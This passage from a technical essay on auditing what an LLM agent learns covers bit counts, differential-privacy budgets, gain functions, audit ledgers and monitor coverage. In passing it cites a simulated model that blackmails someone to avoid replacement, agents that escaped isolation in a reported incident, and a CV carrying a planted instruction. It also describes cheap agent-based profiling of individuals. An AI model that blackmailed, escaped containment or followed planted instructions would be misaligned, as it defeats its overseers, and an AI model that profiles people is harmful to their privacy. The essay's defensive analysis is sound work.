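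Kawamoto and colleagues also give an example in which the noise is not independent. One answer is a random bit, and the other indicates whether that bit matches the secret. Neither reveals anything by itself, but together they reveal the secret. Counting possible answers avoids this problem, because two yes-or-no answers can never form more than four combinations, however they were produced. A counter that counted one bit for each answer would record 2 bits, a safe overestimate of the 1 bit actually revealed.

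### A bit counter beside a privacy filter

The database tool could run a bit counter alongside its privacy filter. The steps would be as follows.

1. The agent submits a question, a list of allowed answers and, for a noisy answer, the ε it wants to spend.
2. The tool counts every outcome the agent could distinguish, including failures and delays. The charge is log₂ of that number.
3. If the charge would exceed the remaining bits, or the privacy filter rejects the ε, the tool refuses without reading the data.
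4. Otherwise, the tool deducts both charges before it runs the query. It does not refund them if the query fails, so every retry costs as much as the first attempt.

As with a privacy filter that serves a single agent, a refusal in step 3 reveals nothing new about the data.

The two accounts would record very different amounts for the same answer. The table assumes that failures look like ordinary answers and that delays are constant.

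| Answer | Bits charged | ε charged |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy count for a region of 50,000, rounded to the nearest hundred | 9 | 0.1 |
| A million randomised reports, one for each customer | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| An exact yes or no about Mrs Okafor's arrears | 1 | no finite value |
| An exact yes or no about closing the Leeds office | 1 | no finite value |

The bit counter would stop the million reports, which the privacy filter might allow, while the filter would stop the exact answer about Mrs Okafor, which carries only one bit. If the agent needs that answer to do its job, the company has to make an exception to the filter, perhaps only for the ten customers whose complaints the agent is handling, but the bit counter would still apply to those answers.

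As with a privacy budget, someone could try to make a limit on bits last longer by deducting only what each answer actually revealed. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, explain why the usual way of measuring this can go wrong. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 7/8 chance that a customer pays by direct debit, and a 1/16 chance each of card and cheque. If it then learns that the customer does not pay by direct debit, its uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy, rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. The usual measure therefore gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, and the counter would increase the agent's remaining allowance even though the agent had learned something.

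Soares and colleagues propose judging the old and new guesses against the best information now available. By that standard, the old guess of direct debit is certainly wrong, and the new guess has a 50% chance of being right. This result is more sensible, but the method requires the agent's prior beliefs, which the company doesn't know. Deducting from the budget based on the number of possible answers is cruder but much easier to check.

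### Labels that estimate an amount

Counting possible answers works badly for free text. A 500-character summary of a complaint would count as about 3,285 bits, even if it said only that the customer was unhappy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much an output reveals about each input, and labels could carry those estimates instead. NeuroTaint, the auditing tool by Cai and colleagues, already attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each label, but the score expresses confidence in the link, not an amount of information.

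*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal calculations to estimate how much information passes from a piece of text to the model's output. The model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. The method calculates how much small changes to one passage's numbers would shift the probabilities of the model's next words, then converts this sensitivity into bits of mutual information. In the paper's example, a hiring agent reads a CV containing a planted instruction to recommend the candidate. The method attributes 82 bits to the instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

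Štorek and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that their measure is an upper bound, but the proof covers only small changes around one fixed prompt. Changing "three months in arrears" to "paid up" is not small in this sense. The number of bits also depends on how large a disturbance the analyst assumes. The method can therefore help find the passages that most influenced an output, but a company could not safely deduct its results from a bit budget.

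*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into an agent's action and removes the labels from the rest. Its preferred method removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven alternatives, although its lead over one of them was not statistically significant. The method kept the labels on almost all the links between an attack and the text that caused it, and no attack got past a policy that required trusted inputs. This may be good enough for detecting attacks, but a limit on what an agent can learn would fail whenever the method removed a label it should have kept.

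Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, train agents to reveal less. They study a chain of agents in which each one has private information and passes its output to the next. They measure each agent's leakage as the mutual information between its output and its own private information. If agent i leaks at most εᵢ, which here is an amount of mutual information and not a privacy loss, they prove that the final output of N agents leaks at most

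Σᵢ 2^(N−i) × εᵢ.

With five agents and a limit of 0.1 each, the bound is 3.1, of which the first agent accounts for 1.6. The bound probably overstates the danger. Processing an output cannot add information about a secret that influenced only that output. So if all the agents' private and public inputs are independent of each other, the total is at most the sum of the individual limits, 0.5. If the public inputs are related, one agent's output can help decode another's, and limits on individual agents may miss the leak.

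During training, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri penalise each agent for its estimated leakage. This typically reduced the estimate by 75–90% in chains of two to five small models. In one test with two agents answering medical questions, the share of sensitive information they protected rose from 38% to 82%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 94% to 88%. The leakage figures come from a method that can miss leaks.

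### Why an estimate is not a ceiling

That method, called MINE, trains a second neural network to distinguish real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled ones. The better it separates them, the higher the estimated leakage. If the network fails to detect a pattern, the estimate is too low, and a more capable observer might still find the pattern. Training agents to reduce the estimate could teach them to leak in ways that this network doesn't detect.

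More test runs help, but they cannot rule out a rare leak. Suppose a tool reveals a random 64-bit access key one time in a million and otherwise returns a blank. Its min-entropy leakage is about 44 bits. A million test runs would have a 37% chance of producing only blanks, which would suggest zero leakage.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the data, samples cannot establish that a leak is large. A lower bound computed from N samples with 99% confidence will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million samples that is about 33 nats, or 47 bits, even if the true figure is in the thousands. The paper also identifies an error in the original MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough. It proposes another estimator that can give realistic values for large amounts of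 information, but guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The agent's chance of guessing a secret is also hard to estimate. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, point out that counting how often each output occurs gives no information about outputs that never appeared in the tests. With free text, almost every output is new. Their alternative bases its estimate on the most similar output seen so far. In one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, this reduced the number of examples needed from 35,016 to 333. In another system, designed so that similar outputs came from different secrets, it needed more examples than simple counting. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that no estimator can guarantee its accuracy on a finite sample, and recommend running several and using the one whose estimate settles fastest.

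## Why equal amounts of information differ in usefulness

Even an exact count of bits would not show how much they help the agent. A one-bit answer can double the agent's chance of guessing a secret. Doubling a tiny chance may make almost no difference, but doubling a 50% chance makes the agent certain to guess correctly.

### A PIN and two doors

Suppose customers confirm payments with a four-digit PIN, and the system locks an account after three wrong tries. An agent that knows nothing about Mrs Okafor's PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. If it learns that the PIN is even, 5,000 possibilities remain, and its chance rises to 3 in 5,000.

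Now suppose the agent is directing a courier to an office with two doors. One is locked, and the courier has time to try only one. The agent picks the right door half the time if it has to guess, and every time if it learns which one is unlocked.

| Answer | Chance before | Chance after | Factor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the PIN is even | 0.03% | 0.06% | 2 | 0.03 percentage points |
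| Which door is unlocked | 50% | 100% | 2 | 50 percentage points |

Both answers carry one bit, but the second adds about 1,700 times as much to the agent's chance of success.

### Gain functions

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced gain functions to describe what an observer could do with a secret. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value of taking action w when the secret is x. For the PIN, an action is a choice of three numbers to try, and the gain is 1 if the PIN is among them and 0 otherwise. Other gain functions reward an observer for guessing part of a secret or for coming close to it.

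The observer chooses the action with the highest expected gain. If π(x) is the prior probability of x, the expected gain before any output is

V(π) = max over w of Σₓ π(x) × g(w, x).

After an output, the observer chooses again using the posterior. Averaging the resulting gains over all outputs of the channel C gives V(π, C). There are then two ways to measure how much the channel has helped:

multiplicative g-leakage = log₂ (V(π, C) ÷ V(π))

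additive g-leakage = V(π, C) − V(π)

Min-entropy leakage is the multiplicative version for an observer who gains only by guessing the whole secret on the first try.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that Mrs Okafor is in arrears, and it can either phone her or send a standard letter. The gain function gives the value of each action to the company:

| Action | She is in arrears | She has paid |
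|---|---|---|
| Phone her | £40 | £0 |
| Send a letter | £5 | £5 |

Without further information, phoning is worth £4 on average and the letter £5, so the agent sends the letter. If the agent can use the tool to find out whether she is in arrears, it phones her in the 10% of cases where that is worth £40 and sends the letter otherwise, for an average of £8.50. The £3.50 increase is the additive leakage, and is the most the company should pay for the answer.

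If the tool uses randomised response at ε = 1 instead, a "yes" raises the agent's estimate to only 23%, but this still makes phoning the better choice. The average gain becomes £6.35, so the noisy answer is worth £1.35. Yet its min-entropy leakage is zero, because after either answer the agent's best guess is still that she has paid.

The same disclosure can also be nearly useless for one goal and decisive for another. In their later paper on additive leakage, Alvim and colleagues consider a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals one user's password. An observer's chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still practically zero. An observer who wants just one password, no matter whose, goes from a chance of about 0.1% to certainty, although the multiplicative leakage is 10 bits in both cases.

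The additive measure can also mislead. A rise from 0.0001% to about 30% seems more serious than a rise from 40% to 70%, although both are increases of about 30 percentage points. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only if it is large on both measures.

### A ceiling for goals nobody listed

A company rarely knows everything an agent might try to do with what it learns. The 2012 paper contains a result, known as the miracle theorem, that holds for every goal with non-negative gains:

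V(π, C) ≤ 2^capacity × V(π),

where the capacity is the min-capacity from the previous section. If a tool's answers carry at most 3 bits in total, they can make the agent's expected gain at most eight times as large, whatever the agent wants and whatever it believed beforehand.

The proof is the earlier argument about guessing, with V(π) in place of the chance of a correct guess. It works only if no gain is negative.

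Researchers in information theory derived a measure called maximal leakage by asking how much an output could help someone guess any function of the secret, even a randomised one. Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024) note in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* that this measure is identical to min-capacity.

A ceiling that covers every goal is useful partly because information can become valuable later. Alvim and colleagues give the example of someone's favourite dish, which might seem harmless until medical researchers link it to a disease. The ceiling also covers secrets that the program never handles. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) describes a user who has a one-letter password, A, B or C, and must change it to a different letter. An onlooker then glimpses enough to rule out one letter as the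 new password. This raises the onlooker's chance of guessing the old password from 1/3 to 1/2, which puts the user at risk if another account still uses it. The chance grows by a factor of 1.5, the most that the capacity of the glimpse allows.

The theorem's ceiling is also tight, because for any prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability, Alvim and colleagues construct a gain function that reaches it. One of their examples is a test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 7% of healthy people. If one patient in 125 has cancer, the best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But for someone who values finding a cancer 124 times as much as correctly ruling one out, the test multiplies the expected gain by 1.83, which is the ceiling for this test.

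The ceiling does not limit the absolute gain, as the two doors show, and it can fail when an action carries a penalty. Suppose the agent can either do nothing or take an action that gains £100 if Mrs Okafor is in arrears and loses £100 if she isn't. If both are equally likely, acting gains nothing on average. If the agent first learns whether she is in arrears, it acts only when she is, so its expected gain rises from zero to £50, and no finite factor can turn zero into £50. Companies use penalties to deter misconduct, and one bit could make a penalised action worth the risk. The company could add £100 to every payoff to remove the negative values, but the theorem would then limit the agent's gain from the answer only to £100.

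Like other leakage figures, the ceiling is an average over outputs, so a single output can reveal more. Suppose the agent asks whether Mrs Okafor's PIN is 4821. On average, the answer doubles the agent's chance of guessing the PIN in one try, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, but if the answer is yes, the agent knows the PIN.

A company could instead look for a limit on absolute gain. For a known prior, Alvim and colleagues show how to calculate the largest additive leakage over all goals if the payoff of any one action varies by at most a fixed amount. When that amount is 1, the limit is 0.5 for the doors and also for the PIN, because an observer might care only about whether the PIN is even. No calculation that covers every goal can show that the door matters more, so someone has to specify what the agent could do with each answer.

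Occasionally one source is at least as useful as another for every goal. Statisticians call this Blackwell's ordering of experiments, and it holds exactly when someone could produce the second source's output by processing the first's. For example, an exact count is at least as useful as the same count rounded to the nearest hundred. But the first and last digits of a PIN carry the same number of bits, and which is more useful depends on what the agent already knows and wants to do.

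### The same ceiling for a privacy budget

Differential privacy has a similar guarantee about payoffs. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, state it as a limit on the cost to a person of taking part in a study. For the customer service agent, it becomes

expected cost with her record ≤ e^ε × expected cost without it,

for any non-negative cost that Mrs Okafor might suffer because of the agent's answers. The expected cost is a sum over answers, and each term is the chance of that answer multiplied by the average cost that follows from it. Using her record can raise each chance by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can raise the whole sum by no more than that. The argument requires that her record affects her only through the answers, so it fails if the agent also reads her file.

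The limit is again a factor, so the possible increase in a person's expected loss depends on how much they would otherwise expect to lose. At ε = 0.1, someone who would otherwise expect to lose £10 could expect to lose up to £1.05 more, while someone who would otherwise expect to lose £10,000 could expect to lose up to about £1,050 more. Hsu and colleagues point out that the guarantee is therefore strongest for events that would be very unlikely without the person's data. They think most privacy harms, such as the release of someone's genome, are of this kind. Ordinary business decisions, such as refusing credit, fit this description less well because they may already be quite likely.

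*Using Participants' Utility Functions to Compare Versions of Differential Privacy* (2023) argues that people should measure changes in expected payoffs as differences instead of ratios. This favours the δ term in the definition. If ε is zero and a payoff can range from £0 to £1,000, using one person's record changes the expected payoff by at most δ × £1,000, or £10 at δ = 0.01. This limits absolute harm, but only if someone can state the largest possible stake. For a stake of £1 million, the limit at the same δ is £10,000.

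The payoff limit applies to the agent's gains as well as to Mrs Okafor's losses, but it covers only what her record contributes, while the miracle theorem covers everything an answer reveals. However, ε protects against a single revealing answer, which capacity does not. Zarrabian and Sadeghi describe a result that, for a single output, the largest possible factor is the ratio of the highest to the lowest entry in that output's column. For randomised response at ε = 1, that ratio is e, or about 2.7. For the question about 4821, it is infinite, because a "yes" is impossible with any other PIN.

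### What the numbers leave out

The value of an answer depends heavily on what the agent already knows. If the agent has found the first three digits of Mrs Okafor's PIN in an old email, ten possibilities remain, and three tries succeed 30% of the time. Learning that the PIN is even doubles that chance to 60%. The answer carries one bit, but it adds a thousand times as much to the chance of success as it would for an agent that knew none of the digits.

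The agent's tools matter just as much. If the system never locked the account, the agent could try all 10,000 PINs, and learning that the PIN was even would only save it time. Knowing that a door is unlocked is of no use to an agent that cannot send anyone there. But if the agent has saved that fact in its notes, the fact could become useful once the company gives the agent a tool for booking couriers, even if the company discloses nothing new.

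Some facts also lose their value quickly. A random six-digit login code carries about 20 bits but may expire within a minute, while a date of birth carries about 15 bits and stays the same for life. Other facts are valuable only while few people know them. Someone could profit from knowing about a merger before it is announced, but not after. In Anthropic's blackmail simulation, the model's threat to reveal an affair would have had no force if everyone had already known about it.

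Leakage formulas also assume that the observer can work out everything that follows from what it sees, however long the calculation takes. A common type of public encryption key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds those primes can compute the private key. Under the formulas, publishing the public key therefore reveals the private key completely, even though ordinary computers using publicly known methods would take far too long to find the primes. The calculated leakage is still a valid upper limit on what an agent can learn, but an agent with more computing power or a better algorithm can get closer to it.

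A short answer can matter much more than a long one. A 256-bit encryption key might unlock a backup copy of the whole customer database. A gigabyte of public text is about 31 million times as large, but the agent may gain almost nothing from it because it can find the same text online or learned much of it in training. A limit of 300 bits would let the key through but block a 500-character summary of a complaint. The miracle theorem doesn't help with the key either, because it allows a factor of 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

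### Inferring what nobody disclosed

What the agent already knows also determines what it can infer from text the company lets it read. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that a model could correctly infer private facts about a person from patterns in other people's data, even if that person's private data never appeared in training.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first comprehensive test of this ability in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, income, location and place of birth. They then asked language models to infer these attributes from each person's comments. In one example, a person complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on their commute. GPT-4 recognised this as a traffic manoeuvre used particularly in Melbourne and concluded that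 the person lived there.

GPT-4's first guess was right for about 85% of the attributes, and in the best result the top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The models saw only the comments, while the human labellers could also see the discussion groups' names and search the internet for the harder cases. The labels were the researchers' judgements from reading the profiles, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers, not with confirmed facts.

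*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, points out that people can make the same inferences and that the models mainly speed them up. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models needed 1/240 of the time and 1/100 of the money that people did. The difference matters because a human employee who reads complaints all day is unlikely to build a profile of every customer, but an agent could do so as a routine part of its work.

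Removing names and addresses from the text gives only limited protection. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, the models could still infer many attributes from clues such as regional slang. *Beyond PII* (2025) likewise finds that such tools do little about indirect clues, such as a landmark that identifies a city. So if the company hides the address field in Mrs Okafor's record but lets the agent read her complaint, the agent may still learn where she lives.

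By 2026, agents could do this with much less starting information. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that begins with little more than a person's name and employer or university. It searches public sources, filters out irrelevant results and reconciles conflicting evidence. The profiles were over 90% accurate, and each took under 10 minutes and cost under $3. Profiling the ten customers who are waiting for replies would therefore cost less than $30.

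Chen and colleagues distinguish between facts stated in a source, facts a model can infer from one source, and facts it can infer only by combining several. In one of their examples, a person posts a screenshot of a conference acceptance email, with the identifying details hidden, and says it is for their first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the site displays the region the user is posting from. If that region has only one university, an agent can look for it in the conference's public list of accepted papers and work out the author's name. Each source is harmless by itself, so this is another case of compositional leakage.

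Accuracy alone doesn't show how much power these inferences give an agent. *Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as maximising accuracy across all users and attributes. This is a gain function that assigns the same value to a correct guess about someone's sex as to one about their income. The evidence is still limited. According to *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), only 5.8% of published work on privacy in language models deals with indirect inference, and much of that concerns older techniques.

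### Writing gain functions for the worst harms

A company might reply that it doesn't need to measure usefulness for every goal. It could write gain functions for the tasks it wants done and the few harms it fears most, then choose answers that help with the tasks and contribute little to the harms.

This can work well when the secret has only a few values. Suppose the agent must decide whether to offer a customer payment by instalments, and the right decision depends only on whether the customer's credit grade, from 1 to 8, is above 4. The company doesn't want the agent to know the exact grade. If all grades are equally likely, the possible disclosures compare as follows:

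| What the tool reveals | Right decision on instalments | Correct guess of the exact grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Whether the grade is above 4 | 100% | 25% |
| The exact grade | 100% | 100% |

The yes-or-no answer is clearly the best choice, since the exact grade adds nothing to the task.

These figures depend on the agent's prior, which the company doesn't know. The company could look for the worst case over all priors, but Alvim and colleagues show that this quickly becomes difficult as the number of possible values grows. For an observer who wants to guess the exact secret, the largest additive gain always occurs at a prior that treats some subset of the values as equally likely and rules out the rest. There are 255 such priors for eight grades, but more than 10³⁰ for 100 possible values. They also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method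 for all cases probably does not exist.

A more serious problem is that a gain function covers only the actions someone has thought of. A company that had listed unauthorised payments and leaks to competitors would have missed the blackmail threat in Anthropic's simulation. To include it, the company would have had to foresee how the affair, the planned replacement and the model's goal would combine. It can add blackmail now, but a more capable agent may find other uses for information that seem just as unlikely beforehand.

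Even for a harm on the list, the company may not know which data bear on it. It could write a gain function for finding out where a customer lives and apply it to the address field, but miss the remark about a hook turn. To calculate how much a complaint reveals about location, the company would need to know how likely every possible complaint is from a person in each place, and nobody has those probabilities for ordinary text. The company could instead ask a strong language model to infer the customer's location from each complaint, and withhold the complaints for which it succeeds. That would catch many obvious cases, but the agent, with its own notes and a different training history, might succeed where that model failed.

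## Whether an auditor could rely on these measures

A company could combine labels, bits and privacy loss in one ledger, and an auditor could inspect it without relying on the agent's own account of what it knows. The program that runs the agent loop would write an entry each time data entered the context. By noon on Thursday, the customer service agent's ledger might contain these entries:

| Time | What the agent received | Label | Bits | ε | Where it is now |
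|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:02 | Noisy count of arrears in one region, to the nearest hundred | the region's customers | 9 | 0.1 | Monday's notes |
| Mon 10:15 | Mrs Okafor's email, 500 characters | Mrs Okafor | 3,285 | no finite value | a summary in Monday's notes |
| Thu 9:30 | Monday's notes, read back | the region's customers, Mrs Okafor | 0 | 0 | context and notes |
| Thu 9:41 | Whether Mrs Okafor is in arrears, exactly | Mrs Okafor | 1 | no finite value | context |
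| Thu 9:50 | Whether Mr Hughes's credit grade is above 4, exactly | Mr Hughes | 1 | no finite value | gone, discarded with a fork |

Reading Monday's notes back adds nothing to the ledger, which already accounts for everything in them. The auditor can add up the entries and get 3,296 bits. For every customer except Mrs Okafor and Mr Hughes, the total ε is at most 0.1, provided that Mrs Okafor's email mentions nobody else. Her email accounts for almost all the bits, though the single bit about her arrears may matter more.

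To fill in the last column, the program needs a record that the summary came from the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a graph that links documents, notes, tool calls and outputs. It separates evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that only influenced it, since a false note can cause an action without supporting it. An auditor who wants to know what the agent has taken in needs the links that record influence.

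### What the agent has received and what it still holds

The totals for bits and ε never fall, because they cover everything the agent has ever received. A label describes only what is in the context or a note now. Suppose the agent saves nothing on Thursday, and the company deletes Monday's notes on Friday:

| Event | Total bits | Total ε for most customers | Labels on what the agent holds |
|---|---|---|---|
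| Thursday's session ends | 3,296 | 0.1 | the region's customers, Mrs Okafor |
| The company deletes Monday's notes | 3,296 | 0.1 | none |
| The agent asks for the regional count again, with fresh noise | 3,305 | 0.2 | the region's customers |

The last column is correct only if no other copy survives. The agent might be able to reopen the replies it sent, for example.

Subtracting the ε of a deleted answer from the total can give a figure that is too low. Suppose the agent counts arrears in a town, finds the number high, and then asks for a count on each street. If the company deletes only the first count, the agent can still infer that it was high, because otherwise it would not have asked for the street counts. The full total remains a safe limit on what the agent still holds from the database.

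A company therefore needs the totals to tell Mrs Okafor how much the agent could ever have learned from her record. The current labels are more relevant for judging what the agent could do now, though they don't show how much of each source remains.

### Covering every path

The totals are upper bounds only if all data that reach the agent pass through the monitor, the program that checks requests and writes the ledger. Security researchers call this requirement complete mediation. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the checks can be spread across several components, such as a tool gateway and a network proxy, as long as together they cover every relevant action and the agent cannot bypass them.

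Real systems often fail to control where information flows. The paper analyses eleven attacks on agents, all of which involved information going somewhere it should not have gone, and attributes three of them partly to incomplete mediation. In one case, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its designers had exempted a common network command that could also send out secrets.

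An agent with a command line is especially hard to monitor, because a short script can read a thousand files and print one line. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for such agents. It is generally impossible to reconstruct a program's exact data flow from its requests to the operating system, so the monitor counts any information that a command may have moved, even if it didn't. A ledger built this way would still be an upper bound, but it might list all thousand files as sources for the one line.

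Limiting what the agent learns has one advantage over limiting what it discloses. Data can leave through any channel the agent can influence, but during a task the model can read only the text in its context. The auditor could therefore ask the operator of the server that runs the model to keep a separate copy of that text and compare it with the ledger. Any text without a ledger entry would have reached the model through a path that the monitor missed. The comparison would not reveal data that one script saved for another, or text that the agent sent to a second model elsewhere.

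### Correct labels and a working monitor

Even with complete mediation, the ledger is misleading if data are mislabelled on entry. Lahjouji and Colaco note that files, unlike databases, usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent can read all of any file it can open. If an employee exports the arrears table to a spreadsheet called "March figures", the monitor may label it as an ordinary staff document. Every later label would then be wrong, even though the tracking worked. The auditor could test for this by planting invented customers in the database and searching unlabelled files for their names.

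The trusted computing base also has to work. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it includes the operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the policy, the monitor and the code that spreads labels. For this ledger, it would also include the noise generator and the program that counts possible answers. The paper recommends keeping these parts small and single-purpose, which leaves an agent less to attack.

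The company must also protect the ledger itself. A standard method is to store in each entry a short cryptographic digest of the previous one, so that altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the next. The auditor would need to keep a recent digest, because otherwise the company could alter an entry and recompute every digest after it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little reporting of such safeguards in the 71 works they reviewed. The agent should also have no access to the ledger. Otherwise, after the company deleted Monday's notes, the agent could still look up which customers it had dealt with.

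### Whether a capable agent would find a way around

Decades of experience with operating systems, which routinely run untrusted programs, suggest that such a system is achievable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that explicit rules have advantages over relying on the model's good behaviour, because an auditor can trace a decision to a particular rule and check the rules against a specification. If the company allows fewer actions and the monitor still works, everything blocked before stays blocked, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee.

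The paper also considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find weaknesses in whatever confines it. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents in internal tests escaped their isolation and compromised systems at both companies. The paper argues that this does not show containment is impossible, because the protections did not apply established principles across the whole boundary. It acknowledges that a complete boundary is hard to build and validate, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

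Before relying on the ledger, an auditor has to decide whether the system has any paths that the monitor doesn't cover, because an agent that finds one leaves no entry, and the ledger looks the same as if the agent had learned nothing. This risk grows as models improve, unless the company also improves the monitor. A ledger is therefore more credible for an agent that can use only a database tool with a few types of query than for one that can run any command on a networked computer.

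### What a proof can establish

Lean can check a proof that the monitor's code has a stated property, as it did for LLMbda's theorem, so an auditor does not have to judge all of the code by reading it. The rules in *Tether* also come with Lean proofs, and the verified version of those rules compiles directly into the monitor that runs.

*PerMIT* (2026) applies the same approach to an agent's stored memory. It keeps approved notes separate from untrusted ones and proves that changing the untrusted notes does not affect anything the protected model can observe. The result holds however the model behaves, but only under stated conditions on the deployment, the inputs and the starting state. An auditor would still have to check that the company's system meets those conditions.

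Proofs are also available for the code that generates the noise. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes SampCert, a collection of verified programs for privacy. Amazon Web Services deployed SampCert's random-number samplers, which have a simple interface, but not its verified queries, which would have been harder to fit into an existing database. An auditor must also trust the small amount of code that converts the samplers to ordinary programming languages.

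*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) discusses another option, zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a particular algorithm without showing the auditor the customers' data. The proofs do not establish that the algorithm has the ε the company claims.

### Testing a claimed ε

Where no proof exists, an auditor can test the claim by experiment. For example, if the database tool is supposed to provide ε = 1 for a count but a programming mistake has halved the noise, an experiment could reveal the error.

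1. The auditor builds two invented databases that differ in one customer's record. One has 412 customers in arrears and the other has 411.
2. The auditor runs the tool 10,000 times on each.
3. For each answer, the auditor guesses "412" if the answer is 412 or more, and "411" otherwise.
4. The auditor counts how often the guess is "412" for each database. It is about 50% for the first (the hit rate) and 6.8% for the second (the false alarm rate).

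Differential privacy requires

hit rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a false alarm rate of 6.8% allows a hit rate of at most 18.4%. The measured hit rate was 50%, so the claim is false. The measured rates imply that ε is at least ln(50 ÷ 6.8), or about 2. After allowing for chance, the auditor could report a lower bound of about 1.9.

If the two databases had differed only in a customer's address, the counts would have matched and the lower bound would have been zero, even though the tool had the same fault. An audit can therefore show that a claim is false, but finding no violation does not prove the claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an audit that finds no violation gives customers assurance at some level of confidence, but that confidence covers only the databases and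 the guessing method the auditor tried.

### What recent audits found

Experiments like this work well for simple tools, but they reveal little about where a fault lies. Cebere and colleagues developed a method that runs a program on one database and records what each noise-adding step receives and returns. It then runs the program on a neighbouring database, making each of those steps return its recorded output. If the rest of the program behaves differently the second time, private data must have bypassed the noise. The method also checks whether the inputs to each step differ between the two runs by more than the declared sensitivity.

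An audit of 12 open-source libraries found 13 violations, even though it stopped checking each implementation at its first bug. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data generator could run two noisy calculations on the same column but count only one, so it reported a privacy loss of ε when the real loss was 2ε. One function in SmartNoise SDK removed extreme values from the data, then ran its calculation on the original version. A mistake in SmartNoise SQL's privacy odometer instead made its readings unnecessarily high. The same kinds of component would supply the ε column of the ledger. The audit detected no violations in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy.

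Sometimes a privacy proof covers the wrong calculation. Training a machine learning model privately involves adding noise to a sum and often dividing the result by the batch size. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that many published analyses leave out the division, even though dividing can reveal whether a record was present. In tests on small datasets, four implementations leaked more than their claimed guarantees allowed. Three of them used Opacus, Meta's library for private training, in which Cebere and colleagues found a related fault.

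An audit of private training is much less informative when it finds no violation than when it finds one. Training a large model thousands of times would take too much compute, so some auditors insert many test records, called canaries, into a single run and then try to identify which ones were used in training. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that the lower bounds from this method are valid but can be far too low. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), specially designed canaries gave a lower bound of about 0.39 for image models with a claimed ε of 8. Access to the model can change the odds that a record was used in training by a factor of at most about 1.5 if ε is 0.39, but almost 3,000 if ε is 8. The audit alone cannot show where in that range the true value lies. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that audits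 of realistic private training are still far from being both efficient and accurate.

A better test can also overturn a reassuring result. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models further on Enron emails, using a language model to write unusual but plausible emails as canaries. In some privately trained models, these canaries revealed leakage when every older type of canary showed almost none. Mitchell and colleagues describe a low leakage reading as "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for calling a model private.

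### Knowledge in the model's weights

The ledger starts at zero, even though the agent's model may already have learned about the company, or even about Mrs Okafor, from training data that never passed through the monitor. The ledger can still limit what new answers add, but it cannot show how much information the agent has in total.

Counting the bits a model can store does not help much here. A model with a billion 16-bit weights can hold at most 16 billion bits, a valid ceiling but about five million times the ledger's total for the week.

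Training can have its own ε if the developer uses differential privacy from the start. The usual method, DP-SGD, repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, it calculates how the weights should change to fit that example better.
3. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, which limits the influence of one example.
4. It adds up the changes, adds random noise, and uses the result to update the weights.

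An accounting program combines the privacy losses from all the training updates. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters that was trained using this method. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

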